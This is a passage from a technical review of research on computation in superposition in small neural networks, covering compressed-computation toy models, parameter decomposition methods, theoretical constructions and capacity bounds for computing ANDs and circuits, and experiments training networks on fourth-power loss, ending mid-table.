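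This suggested a way to set the weights by hand. Semi-non-negative matrix factorization (SNMF) approximates a matrix as the product of two smaller ones, one of which has no negative entries. Bhagat and colleagues applied it to the mixing matrix, with the identity added for the ReLU term, and used the non-negative factor as W_in. The resulting network beats the naive loss without training on the task, and its loss rises and falls with σ in a similar way.

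However, its loss is higher than the trained network's, it beats the naive solution over a narrower range of σ, and its weights are less sparse. The relation between its weights and M also looks quite different. Bhagat and colleagues say they did not fully reverse engineer the model. They also leave open why reducing the rank of M sometimes raised the loss and sometimes lowered it. The dimension-counting argument doesn't complete the explanation, because it identifies which patterns are worth keeping but not how 50 ReLU neurons should divide them up.

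### How strong is the case?

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that the experiments connect the lower loss to the mixing, but note that the curves come from single runs, with no random seeds or error bars reported.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since repeated the most important case. They removed the residual connection, set the activation probability to 0.02 and trained with squared error. The network learned half the features perfectly and ignored the others. They measured how unevenly the errors were spread across features by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. This ratio would be exactly 1 if half the features had no error and the rest had equal errors. It was 0.999 and varied by at most 0.003 across ten seeds. The check isn't fully independent, since Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, including the one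 that introduced the model. But it addresses the concern about single runs for this case, and the dimension-counting argument implies the same failure to beat the naive loss.

Whether the original model "computes" 100 functions still depends partly on what "computes" means. Each neuron serves many features, and every feature gets a ReLU-shaped response at roughly 60 to 70% of full strength. But when the 50 patterns that suit the mixed task are applied to clean labels, the rough calculation gives a loss of about 0.09, slightly worse than computing half the functions exactly. Leakage therefore adds at least as much loss as the extra coverage removes. The original model's low loss was supposed to be evidence that the network had found a better tradeoff, but it no longer is, because the mixing explains it.

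### A different solution for dense inputs

Networks trained on dense inputs also beat the naive loss, but for a different reason. When each feature is active with a probability of about 0.2 or more, the trained network uses one neuron for each of half the features and almost ignores the rest, which is nearly the naive solution. Its loss is lower because its outputs for the ignored features are slightly positive on average.

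These networks have no biases, so they can't add a constant to an output directly. Bhagat and colleagues proposed that they approximate one by giving an ignored output a small positive weight from every neuron. The output then receives a small share of all the other features' activity. When many features are active at once, that sum is fairly steady and works like a constant.

The ReLU of a feature that is active with probability p averages p/4. Always guessing this average instead of zero lowers the expected squared error from p/6 to p/6 − p²/16, a relative reduction of 3p/8. This is 7.5% at p = 0.2 but only about 0.4% at p = 0.01. An imitation bias is noisier than a real constant, so it reduces the error less.

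Bhagat and colleagues tested the idea by building the solution by hand. They gave half the features a neuron each and set every output weight of the remaining features to the same small positive number. On clean labels, this network closely matched or outperformed the trained ones in the dense range. At activation probabilities of 0.1 or lower, no value of that number brought the loss below the naive loss. The dense solution therefore involves neither mixing nor sharing neurons to compute more ReLUs.

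Braun and colleagues suspected that their model depended too little on sparsity to be an example of computation in superposition because they had tested each network only at the activation probability it was trained on. Networks trained at low probabilities learned the sparse solution and those trained at high probabilities learned the dense one, and each solution beat the naive loss in its own range. Bhagat and colleagues tested each network at many probabilities and found that the sparse solution does get worse on dense inputs. Braun and colleagues were right to suspect that their model was not an example of computation in superposition, but their evidence was an artefact of how they had measured it.

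### What happens to the decomposition results?

When Apollo Research announced APD, it described the ground-truth decomposition of its toy models as known. For the compressed computation models, it presumed that the network contains 100 mechanisms, each computing one ReLU. The main evidence for this was the low loss, which turned out not to show that the network had found an efficient way to compute 100 functions. Nobody has fully worked out what the network does instead.

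When Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD, they cited Bhagat and colleagues in a footnote for further discussion of how the model may perform its task, but they still counted the model among those with known mechanisms. They also wrote that SPD's results seemed to fit a then-unpublished mathematical framework for computation in superposition. This agreement is now weak evidence, because the model probably isn't an example of what the framework describes. A simpler explanation for SPD's undivided W_out is that 100 activation patterns can't be linearly independent in 50 dimensions.

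The comparison both teams relied on couldn't have revealed the problem. They compared their parts with the target network by neuron contributions, which for feature 7 multiply how strongly a neuron reads feature 7 by how strongly it writes to output 7. This leaves out the corrections for mixing, which involve neurons that read feature 7 and write to other outputs, such as output 12. A part of W_in that matches all the contributions for feature 7 has the right connections from feature 7 to the neurons, but the match doesn't show that those connections only compute the ReLU of feature 7. They also help cancel feature 7's overlaps with 99 other directions.

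Much of the decomposition work is still valid, however. APD and SPD compare their reduced networks with the trained network's outputs, never with the correct answers to the task, so a decomposition can correctly describe the weights even if everyone was mistaken about why training produced them. SPD's finding that an input with one active feature needs only one part of W_in is about those weights, and it holds with or without mixing.

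APD and SPD both aim to use as few parts as possible on each input. By that standard, splitting W_in by feature is still better than splitting it into about 50 parts, one for each pattern that the network keeps, as the role of M might suggest. The second split would have half as many parts, but each pattern involves nearly all the features, so a single active feature would need almost all 50 parts. The role of M also doesn't affect the disagreement between the two methods over W_out, which concerns how accurately each split reproduces the trained network.

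The results no longer provide evidence that either method works on a network that benefits from computing in superposition. A critic of SPD made this point in the online discussion of the paper, and added that the fixed embedding makes the model unlike a real network. Training can adjust how features interfere in a language model's residual stream, but here the interference is random and fixed, so the MLP can only adapt to it.

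The two- and three-layer models have the same weakness. They use the same kind of fixed embedding and its transpose, so what their layers add to the output must also approximate ReLU(x) + Mx. The limit on clean labels also applies, because their layers' output weights have only 50 or 51 columns in total for 100 or 102 functions. Bhagat and colleagues experimented only with one layer, so it isn't known how each layer of the deeper models contributes to exploiting the mixing.

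## What can residual MLPs compute in superposition in theory?

The standard model probably doesn't compute in superposition, but researchers have proved that networks can by choosing the weights by hand. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with N neurons per layer can compute roughly N² different functions of sparse inputs. It can't compute many more than that, because its weights can't hold enough information to specify them. The proofs assume few inputs are active at once, and most also assume every input is 0 or 1. The constructions that still work over many layers are for MLPs without a residual stream.

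### All pairs at once

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni introduced the usual test problem, universal-AND, in 2024. The input is a list of F numbers, each 0 or 1. For every pair of inputs, the network has to output 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs.

A single neuron can compute the AND of one pair of inputs exactly, because ReLU(b_i + b_j − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Using one neuron per pair therefore takes 4,950 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) proves that far fewer are enough when F is large and only a small, fixed number of inputs can be active at once.

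In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs, which includes any given input with probability p. The neuron gives each input in its subset a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of those inputs are active. The neurons that read input 1 form a random sparse code for that input. Averaging the activations of the neurons that read both input 1 and input 2 gives the AND of the two inputs.

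Suppose there are 2,000 neurons and p is 0.1. About 200 neurons read input 1, and about 20 of those also read input 2.

| Active inputs | Activations of the 20 shared neurons | Average | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | all 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | all 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | about two are 1, the rest 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | about two are 2, the rest 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

Each further active input adds an error of about p, because about that fraction of the shared neurons happens to read it too. A smaller p reduces the error but leaves fewer neurons that read both inputs of a pair. Hänni and colleagues set p = (log F)²/√N for N neurons, which makes the error about 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. To keep every output within ε of the right answer, they need

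$$N = \tilde{O}(1/\varepsilon^2)$$

neurons, where the tilde means that the formula leaves out powers of log F. The number of inputs matters only through those logarithms.

But the logarithms are large at the sizes of toy models. With 100 inputs and p = 0.1, the formula for p gives about 45,000 neurons, nine times as many as the naive solution. With 1,000 inputs it gives about 228,000, compared with 499,500 for the naive solution. The formula includes a generous margin to ensure that every pair works, which the example with 2,000 neurons does not guarantee. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as networks get very large.

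They also explain why they require a small error on every output, rather than just a threshold that separates the ones from the zeros. With only a threshold, the values can lie arbitrarily close to it on both sides. They prove that an MLP layer then can't always compute the AND of two such features, however wide it is.

So far, every input has had its own dimension. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer can first estimate each one with a dot product, and the matrix for this step can be multiplied into W_in. For this case, the paper's theorem gives a width of Õ(√F/ε²), although its abstract gives a larger one, Õ(F^{2/3}).

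### Untrained layers contain the ANDs too

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights and no biases represents every pairwise AND. The read-off for inputs 1 and 2 adds the activations of neurons whose weights for those inputs have the same sign and subtracts the activations of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If only input 1 is active, a neuron's activation doesn't depend on its weight for input 2, so the two groups cancel on average. If both are active, the weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. A short calculation gives average activations of about 0.80 and 0.33, in units of the weights' standard deviation, and this difference signals the AND.

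The theorem makes it more plausible that a trained network could contain something similar, since training would not have to build it from scratch. It also implies that a linear probe, trained to detect a property in a network's activations, may find the AND of two features in an untrained layer. Finding the AND in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

### Errors over several layers

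A later layer computes with the earlier layer's slightly wrong values. Suppose an AND neuron receives two inputs of 1.05 where both should be 1. It outputs 1.05 + 1.05 − 1 = 1.10. If each later layer receives two such values from the layer before it, the error doubles at every layer, and the next three layers output 1.20, 1.40 and 1.80.

With Boolean values there is a remedy, because a value of 1.05 can only be an inaccurate 1. Two ReLUs are enough to round it:

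$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1.5).$$

This function is 0 for x ≤ 0.25 and 1 for x ≥ 0.75. A network in superposition has too few neurons to give each feature two, so features must share neurons in its error-correction layers as well. Hänni and colleagues proved that such a layer can take F Boolean features packed into N dimensions and return the same features with less interference, provided that the interference starts small and F is at most about N^{1.5}.

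A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. If each feature uses about √N neurons, each neuron reads about F/√N features. Each reading is off by about 1/√N in a random direction, so the errors at one neuron add up to about

$$\sqrt{F/\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{F/N^{1.5}},$$

which is small only if F is well below N^{1.5}.

Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with error-correction layers to build a plain MLP that emulates a Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) with L layers of F gates each. The MLP has 2L layers of width Õ(F^{2/3}s²), where s is the largest number of gates that are on in any layer of the circuit. The construction works for all but a negligible fraction of the sparse inputs, and L can be any polynomial in F. In a residual network, an error-correction layer would also have to cancel the old errors, since they stay in the residual stream.

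### Compressing whole networks

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) of Apollo Research generalised the approach beyond logic gates in *Circuits in Superposition*. They compress T small residual MLPs with unrelated tasks into one large residual MLP. Only k of the small networks receive a nonzero input at a time.

Suppose each small network has n neurons per layer and a stream of r dimensions, and the large network has N neurons and R dimensions. The construction assigns each small network a random r-dimensional subspace of the large stream. It then divides the large neurons at random into groups of n, picks about log N of the groups, and puts one copy of the small layer in each, so each small neuron is copied onto about log N large neurons. It uses a new random division for every small network, and each large neuron is used by many small networks.

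In matrix form, the large layer's weights are sums with one term per small network:

$$W_{in} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t\,W_{in,t}\,E_t^{T}, \qquad W_{out} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{c_t}\,E_t\,W_{out,t}\,V_t^{T}.$$

Here E_t places small network t's stream in the large one, V_t copies its neurons, and c_t is the number of copies. The output weights average over the copies, so a few neurons that misfire because another network is using them do little damage. (That the weights form such a sum is also the premise of parameter decomposition.)

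The tighter limit comes from reading the stream. The subspaces can't all be perpendicular, so each small network picks up some of what the others have written. The overlap with k active networks is about √(kr/R). Each large neuron holds the input weights of about Tn log N/N small neurons, which all pick up noise independently, so the noise at one neuron is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,T\,n\,r\,\log N}{N R}}.$$

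Keeping this below a fixed tolerance requires NR to be larger than kTnr log N. The large layer has 2NR weights and each small layer has 2nr, so the limit on T depends on the ratio of weights, not the ratio of neurons. For example, if each small network has ten neurons and ten stream dimensions and the large network has 1,000 of each, 100 small networks would fit with separate neurons. The ratio of weights is 10,000. Dividing by log N ≈ 7 and k = 5 gives room for about 290 small networks in superposition, if the formula's unknown constant is 1.

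Bushnaq and Mendel give a reason to expect a limit of this kind for any construction. Specifying an operation takes some minimum number of bits, and the network has to store those bits in its weights. The number of independent operations a network can perform is therefore limited by how many bits its weights can store, even though it can have more features than stream dimensions.

### The correction

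The construction relied on showing that if errors are small after one layer, they stay small after the next. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) reported in *Circuits in Superposition 2* that this part was wrong, because the errors grow too quickly over several layers.

The 2024 calculation included the interference that active networks cause when their activations are correct. But after the first layer, some signal has leaked into the inactive networks (the 2025 work calls all the small networks "circuits"), so their activations are no longer exactly zero. The large network applies the weights of all T circuits to every input, so each inactive circuit processes its leaked signal and passes it on. Unless this noise is suppressed, the error grows by a factor of about √(Tn/N) per layer. If the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network, as superposition is meant to allow, that factor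 is greater than 1. With 1,000 circuits of four neurons per layer in a large network with 1,000 neurons per layer, the error roughly doubles at every layer.

The new construction is a plain MLP. It copies each circuit neuron onto S neurons of the large network, and no two circuit neurons share more than one of these. It also reshuffles the assignments at every layer, so that a circuit doesn't keep receiving noise from the same other circuits. Most importantly, it requires an inactive circuit's neurons to output exactly zero even when their input, which should be zero, is slightly off. The flat part of the ReLU then removes this noise, except in the few neurons that active circuits are using.

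For example, suppose each circuit has an on-signal, which is 1 when the circuit is active and 0 when it is not, and S = 6. Circuit A's signal uses neurons 1 to 6 and circuit B's uses neurons 6 to 11, so they share neuron 6.

- If only A is active, neurons 1 to 6 have activation 1. Reading B's signal means averaging neurons 6 to 11, which gives 1/6, or about 0.17, instead of 0. The rounding function f returns 0 for any value up to 0.25, so the error disappears.
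- If both are active, neuron 6 receives both signals and has activation 2. The average for A is 7/6, or about 1.17, and f returns 1. This error disappears too.
- If A is active together with a third circuit C, which shares neuron 7 with B, the average for B is 2/6, or about 0.33. Now f returns 2 × 0.33 − 0.5 = 0.17. Circuit B is partly on when it should be off, and it starts to leak into its own neighbours at the next layer.

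The rounding works only because the on-signal has two possible values. If A's signal could be any number, there would be no way to tell whether a reading of 1.17 should be 1 or 1.17. Errors in continuous quantities therefore remain, and the construction can only slow their growth.

Linsefors and Bushnaq calculate that, from the second layer onwards, the typical error in an active circuit is about

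$$\sqrt{\frac{(l-1)\,k\,T\,n^2}{N^2}}$$

at layer l, so it grows with the square root of the depth. Requiring every circuit to work on every allowed input gives a stricter limit:

$$T_{max} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{N^2}{k^2 n^2}\right).$$

The main conclusion from 2024 still holds, because N² and n² are the numbers of weights in a layer of the large network and a layer of a circuit, respectively. The construction now controls noise differently and places different requirements on the circuits.

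The standard residual MLPs don't meet that requirement. If 0.05 leaks into an inactive feature, it passes straight through, because ReLU(0.05) = 0.05. A small negative bias would fix this while making the outputs for active features slightly wrong, but these models have no biases.

The largest errors also don't appear until the second layer, because the designer can place the original inputs so that the first layer reads them without error. A one-layer toy model therefore doesn't include the main difficulty. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest adding noise to the inputs of such a model to imitate a later layer. In Linsefors's preliminary experiments, trained one-layer networks connected each circuit to only a few neurons when the inputs were noisy, but not when they were clean. This agrees with her expectation that each circuit must use few neurons, because a neuron that lets signal through also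 lets noise through.

The corrected mathematics covers residual networks only in a footnote, which states that the results generalise to them if one embeds the circuits differently from the 2024 version.

### Testing the corrected construction

In a follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, the team set the weights of such a network by hand. Each circuit whose on-signal is 1 rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle at every layer. Each circuit has four neurons, two for the vector and two for rounding the on-signal. Plain rotations would not have worked because they don't return exactly zero for a small nonzero input.

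The team fitted 557 circuits into layers of 1,000 neurons, where only 250 would fit if they shared no neurons. With up to three circuits active, the average circuit did better than a trivial guess for the first three of the five rotations. All 557 circuits beat the guess for only the first two rotations with one circuit active, and only the first with two active. With three active, at least one circuit failed to beat the guess even on the first rotation.

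The errors also grew faster than the theory predicts. The calculations assume that noise never switches on a neuron that no active circuit is using. Once enough leaks exceed 0.25, as with circuits A and C above, that assumption fails. The extra active neurons pass on more noise, which activates still more neurons. The team called this a "seizure".

For these sizes, N²/n² is 62,500, more than a hundred times the number of circuits they fit. In the discussion below the post, one of the authors said that the framework works when T(n/N)² is below 0.004. With 1,000 neurons, this means fewer than 250 circuits, and 250 would fit without superposition. If the same threshold holds for wider layers, superposition fits more circuits only when the layer has more than 1,000 neurons. A layer of 10,000 neurons could hold 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as if each circuit had its own neurons.

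### How much can any network compute?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that no construction can do much better than these, at least for a network that must be able to compute any chosen set of ANDs.

Their basic argument relies on counting. Suppose someone picks an ordered list of G pairs from F inputs, and the network has to output the AND of each pair. Different lists require different weights, so the weights need at least as many possible settings as there are lists. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so specifying one pair takes about 19 bits and specifying 1,000 takes about 18,900 bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, the network needs at least 2,370 weights, about as many as in a 49-by-49 matrix.

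In general, the weights need at least on the order of G log G bits. If the network consists of a fixed number of N-by-N matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight, it follows that

$$N = \Omega\big(\sqrt{G \log G}\big),$$

where Ω means "at least a constant times". Equivalently, N neurons can compute at most about N²/log N ANDs. The bound on the bits holds for any architecture and any nonlinear function, so it covers residual MLPs too. Adler and Shavit also extend it to networks that give wrong answers on a fraction of inputs. In that case two choices of pairs could share the same weights if they rarely lead to different outputs, so the proof counts only choices that differ on many inputs.

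Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing with them, since N neurons can hold exponentially many features in superposition. A network that can apply any reordering to 1,000 features needs about 8,500 bits, even though reordering computes nothing new.

The bound applies to a network that can compute any task in a family, as Shi and colleagues also stress. Universal-AND is a single task, so it doesn't violate the bound even though its width grows only with powers of log F. The layer treats all pairs alike, so its weights don't have to encode which ANDs are needed. That information is in the read-off vectors, one per pair, which aren't counted in the width. A network that used the ANDs in later layers would have to store the choice of pairs in its own weights.

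Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their bound, with O(√G log G) neurons. For 1,000 ANDs, that is about 220 neurons times an unknown constant. Its central idea is to assign a random set of neurons, called an output channel, to each AND instead of to each input. Each active input of the AND adds 1 to every neuron in the channel, and a bias of −1 keeps the neurons off unless both inputs are active.

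Output channels work well when each input takes part in few ANDs, at most about G^{1/4}. A busier input would send signals into too many channels. For ANDs of two busy inputs, Adler and Shavit assign codes to the inputs, as Hänni and colleagues do, and they handle pairs with only one busy input separately. A final rounding step makes the outputs exactly 0 or 1, so one can chain any number of these blocks without errors building up.

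These results depend on the inputs being sparse. The main construction allows two active inputs, and allowing v multiplies the required network size by a factor that grows like 2^v. Without any sparsity, computing arbitrary ANDs in one layer with noticeably fewer neurons than ANDs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, an open conjecture in complexity theory.

### What the proofs assume

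| Result | What the network computes | Active at once | Error | Capacity, up to logarithms and constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, one layer | ANDs of all pairs of Boolean inputs | a fixed number | below ε per output | all pairs, with 1/ε² neurons |
| Hänni and colleagues, deep | any sparse Boolean circuit | s per layer | below ε, on almost all inputs | (N/s²)^{1.5} gates per layer |
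| Linsefors and Bushnaq | small MLPs that tolerate noise when inactive | k circuits | small compared with the signal | N²/(k²n²) circuits |
| Adler and Shavit | any chosen ANDs of Boolean inputs | two inputs | none | N² ANDs |

All four rows describe constructed weights, and none of the proofs shows that gradient descent would find such a solution. The theorem about random layers comes closest to a claim about learning, but it only establishes that suitable read-off vectors exist. The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Adler and Shavit cite later work that found output channels in small trained networks, while *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model trained on universal-AND.

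There is also reason to doubt that training with squared error would lead to these solutions. The proofs limit the largest error on any one output, whereas squared error adds up the squared errors on all of them. In the earlier example with 2,000 neurons and 100 inputs, if two inputs are active, one of the 4,950 outputs should be 1 and the rest should be 0. Rounding the outputs would almost always give the right answers. But the squares of the small errors on the other 4,949 outputs sum to about 6, while a network that outputs zero for everything has a total squared error of 1.

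## What training makes a small network compute in superposition?

A small network learns to share its neurons among many functions when its training loss penalizes many small errors less than a few large ones. Squared error doesn't do this. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 neurons on the fourth power of the error instead, the network computed the ReLU of all 100 features about equally well, and most of its mechanism was simple. Two other one-layer networks, trained on different tasks, also share neurons, but one does so quite differently.

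### From the square to the fourth power

The new network has no residual connection, because Bhagat and colleagues had traced the standard model's low loss to the mixing that this connection adds. The main version also drops the random embedding, so W_in reads the 100 features directly. Each feature is active with probability 0.02, which makes two active features per input on average. Training minimises the average, over all outputs and inputs, of

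$$\big(\hat{y}_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)\big)^4.$$

Even without the residual connection, the network learns the naive solution under squared error. An example with two features and one neuron shows why the loss exponent matters. Suppose one feature at a time is active, with the value 1. The neuron can compute the output for feature 1 perfectly and ignore feature 2, or it can read both features and write to both outputs at half strength.

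| | Errors on the two outputs, feature 1 active | Errors on the two outputs, feature 2 active | Average squared loss | Average fourth-power loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron serves feature 1 only | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neuron serves both at half strength | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

Under squared error, the two options give the same loss, as in the earlier calculation of the naive loss. Under the fourth power, sharing gives a quarter of the loss of the other option, because halving an error divides its square by 4 but its fourth power by 16.

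The tie also occurs with groups larger than pairs. Linda Linsefors and Phil (2026) worked through several ways of packing features into too few neurons and got the same squared error each time. With three features in two dimensions, for example, the best shared arrangement puts the features 120 degrees apart. An active feature with value 1 then comes out at 2/3 and the other two at −1/3, so all three outputs are off by 1/3 and the squares sum to 1/3. Dropping one of the three features also gives 1/3 on average. With fourth powers, the error is 1/27 for the shared arrangement and 1/3 for dropping a feature. They expect the tie in squared error to hold generally when one feature is active, but haven't proved it.

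So superposition and the naive solution tie on squared error, and something else determines which one a network learns. When Linsefors and Phil trained tiny linear networks on inputs with one active feature, squared error produced a different irregular set of directions in each run, while the fourth power of the error produced a regular pattern. The tie alone doesn't explain why the 50-neuron network learned the naive solution with every random seed. Inputs with several active features may be responsible, since Linsefors and Phil's calculations suggest that unshared encodings do slightly better on them.

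### What the fourth power predicts for 100 features

We can extend the two-case calculation to the full model. Suppose the network returns every active feature at strength g. The outputs for single features span at most 50 dimensions, so by the rank argument used earlier for W_out, the squared leaks onto the other 99 outputs must average at least g² per feature. If the leaks are spread evenly, each is about g/10. For a feature with the value 1, the two losses are then

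$$(1-g)^2 + g^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-g)^4 + \frac{g^4}{99}.$$

The squared loss is smallest at g = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, the same as the naive solution's average loss. The fourth-power loss is smallest at g ≈ 0.82, where it is about 0.006, while the naive solution's average is still 0.5. The 0.006 figure is idealised, because no real network spreads its leaks evenly and about six in ten inputs have more than one active feature. In the experiment, the naive solution's loss was about 28 times the trained network's. Imitating a bias on the ignored outputs, which helps on dense inputs, only reduced this to 26 times.

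The exponent does not have to be four. At an exponent of 2.5, the same calculation gives about 0.18 for sharing and still 0.5 for the naive solution, but below 2 the naive solution does better. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The coefficient of variation, which they use to measure how unevenly errors fall across features, was between 0.028 and 0.046 for all five, compared with 0.999 for squared error.

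Measured by squared error, though, the new network is worse than the naive one. It returns active features at a strength of about 0.81, so its squared error for a feature at 1 must be at least 0.19² + 0.81², or about 0.69, when no other feature is active. The naive solution averages 0.5. The paper's chart of squared errors doesn't show this larger error because it covers only inputs on which the feature is positive, which leaves out the leaks onto inactive outputs. The fourth power therefore changed which solution counts as good, rather than helping training find one that training on squared error had missed. Whether many leaks of about 0.08 are acceptable depends on what a later layer would do with them.

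### Codewords

The entries of W_in fall into two separate groups. About one in nine is large and positive, averaging 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The rest are slightly negative, at −0.02 ± 0.01. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the neurons with large entries for a feature that feature's codeword. Each codeword has 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. These counts imply that two codewords share about half a neuron on average, so a typical pair has one neuron in common or none.

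When feature 7 has the value 1, its codeword neurons have activations of about 0.34. Small negative weights give the other 44 or so neurons an input of about −0.02, so their ReLUs output zero.

The output weights then have to recover 100 features from 50 activations. W_in has no exact inverse, but W_out is nearly a scaled copy of the closest substitute, its pseudoinverse. Flattened into vectors, the two matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.996. Replacing the trained W_out with a scaled pseudoinverse raises the loss by only 15%. Because codewords overlap so little, the pseudoinverse is close to a scaled transpose of W_in, so each feature's output depends mostly on the neurons that the feature turns on.

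If this account is right, which neurons fire should determine the output, and their exact activations should matter little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this on every pair of features with codewords of equal length, placing the activations that the first feature produces on the second feature's codeword neurons. The second feature had the largest output in 100% of cases. The test measures only which output is largest, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the value is.

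The outputs are also damped. With a single active feature, the network traces a ReLU with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, and the slope is nearly the same for all 100 features. Overlapping codewords cause leaks, and weaker outputs keep them small, as in the standard model. The idealised calculation above gave 0.82. It ignores codewords, so the close match may be partly luck, but the direction is right, because an unscaled pseudoinverse would return features at about half strength, the best scale for squared error, and the fourth power favours a larger scale.

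### Three numbers and a table of codewords

The network has 10,000 weights. To see how much of its performance the codewords explain, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rebuilt it from a table of zeros and ones and three numbers. Let B be the 50-by-100 matrix with a 1 wherever a neuron belongs to a feature's codeword, and J the matrix of the same size filled with ones. The rebuilt network is

$$W_{in} = a\,B + b\,(J - B), \qquad W_{out} = c\,W_{in}^{+},$$

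where a is the value on the codeword, b the value off it, c the output scale, and the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse. With the trained network's own codewords and the best values of a, b and c, the loss is 1.13 times that of the trained network. A random network's loss is about 56 times as high.

They then replaced the learned codewords with designed ones. Some were random, and others were "biregular", meaning that all codewords have the same length and all neurons serve the same number of features. In half of the designs, they also reduced the overlaps. To do this, they repeatedly picked two features, tried exchanging a neuron between them, and kept the exchange if the sum of squared overlaps didn't rise. They tried 800,000 exchanges per code.

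| Input weights | Output weights | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random codewords of 5 neurons | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Biregular codewords of 5 neurons | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random codewords, overlaps reduced | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Biregular codewords, overlaps reduced | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Learned codewords, two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
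| Learned codewords, every entry fitted | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Learned codewords, two values | trained freely | 1.06 |
| Trained with W_out tied to W_in | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained freely | trained freely | 1.00 |

The best designed code is marginally better than the learned one when both use only three numbers. So the particular codewords that training found don't seem to matter, as long as the codewords overlap little and share the load evenly.

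The last 12% or so is harder to explain. The large entries of W_in aren't all equal, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that serve more features tend to have lower values (correlation −0.82), which seems to relieve overloaded neurons. This accounts for about 67% of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the entries to a biregular code, where every neuron has the same load, the values varied almost as much, so load can't be the whole reason.

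W_out also deviates slightly from the pseudoinverse, and the deviation helps. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) restates a standard result that may help explain why. Among linear readouts that return each feature at full strength, a rescaled pseudoinverse has the smallest total *squared* leakage. Training on fourth powers may instead favor a readout with more squared leakage if its largest leaks are smaller. This is a guess that nobody has tested on the 50-neuron network.

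### How much does training add?

Borobia and colleagues also compared the two losses directly, in small networks with 50 to 400 neurons and twice as many features. For each network, they measured how many on-off features can be active at once with every feature still detectable, even in the worst case, by a threshold on a weighted sum of the activations. After training with squared error, this limit was never more than one. After training with the fourth power of the error, it rose from 4 in networks with 50 neurons to 10 in those with 400.

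An untrained random code reached 3 at 50 neurons and 8 at 400. Most of the gap between the two losses therefore arises because squared error leaves some features with very weak directions, which the fourth power avoids. The fourth power adds only a level or two beyond a random code. This margin also shrank with width in relative terms, from about 42% to 18%, though every network got the same 50,000 training steps and the largest may have needed more. As with the designed codewords, spreading features over random sets of neurons already gives most of the benefit.

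### With the embedding, and at other sizes

The standard model's random embedding might have changed the solution, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim restored it, still without the residual connection. The solution barely changed. Codewords again had 5 to 7 neurons, the swap test succeeded in 99.9% of cases, and the three-number description again had 1.13 times the trained model's loss. Replacing the transposed unembedding with an exact inverse, which removes the overlaps between feature directions, changed the loss by less than 1%. The original model's problem came from combining the embedding with the residual connection, not from the embedding alone.

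They also tried two other sizes:

- With 100 features, 50 neurons and an embedding of only 50 dimensions, the coefficient of variation was 0.20, compared with 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.
- With 1,000 features, 500 neurons and 500 dimensions, it was 0.06.

These cases are closer to language models, because the features outnumber the dimensions that carry them. But the coefficient of variation was the only check, and the results are presented as indications of superposition, not confirmation. That caution is warranted, because a network that outputs zero for everything also spreads its error evenly over all features. A low coefficient is therefore evidence of superposition only together with a low loss or a known mechanism.

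### Dense circuits for the AND of every pair

Shi and colleagues count the absolute-value network that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 as a small example of computation in superposition, and in July 2025 Adam Newgas described a trained network for universal-AND in *Compressed Computation*. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that until very recently there were no toy models in which computation in superposition arose through training.

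Newgas's standard network takes 100 on-off inputs, exactly three of which are active, and passes them through 1,000 ReLU neurons with biases. A trained linear readout then has to give the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs. Three pairs have both inputs active and should give 1, 291 have one active input, and 4,656 have none. Newgas used a root-mean-square loss, weighted so that these three kinds of pair count equally in total. One missed AND therefore counts as much as the same error on 97 pairs with one active input. Like the fourth power, this weighting penalizes faint errors on many inactive outputs only lightly.

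The solution has no sparse codewords. Each neuron reads every input, with one of just two weights. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no visible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, according to which weight they give each input. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their activations are:

| Inputs | A: 0.1 for both | B1: 0.1, −0.25 | B2: −0.25, 0.1 | C: −0.25 for both | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
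|---|---|---|---|---|---|
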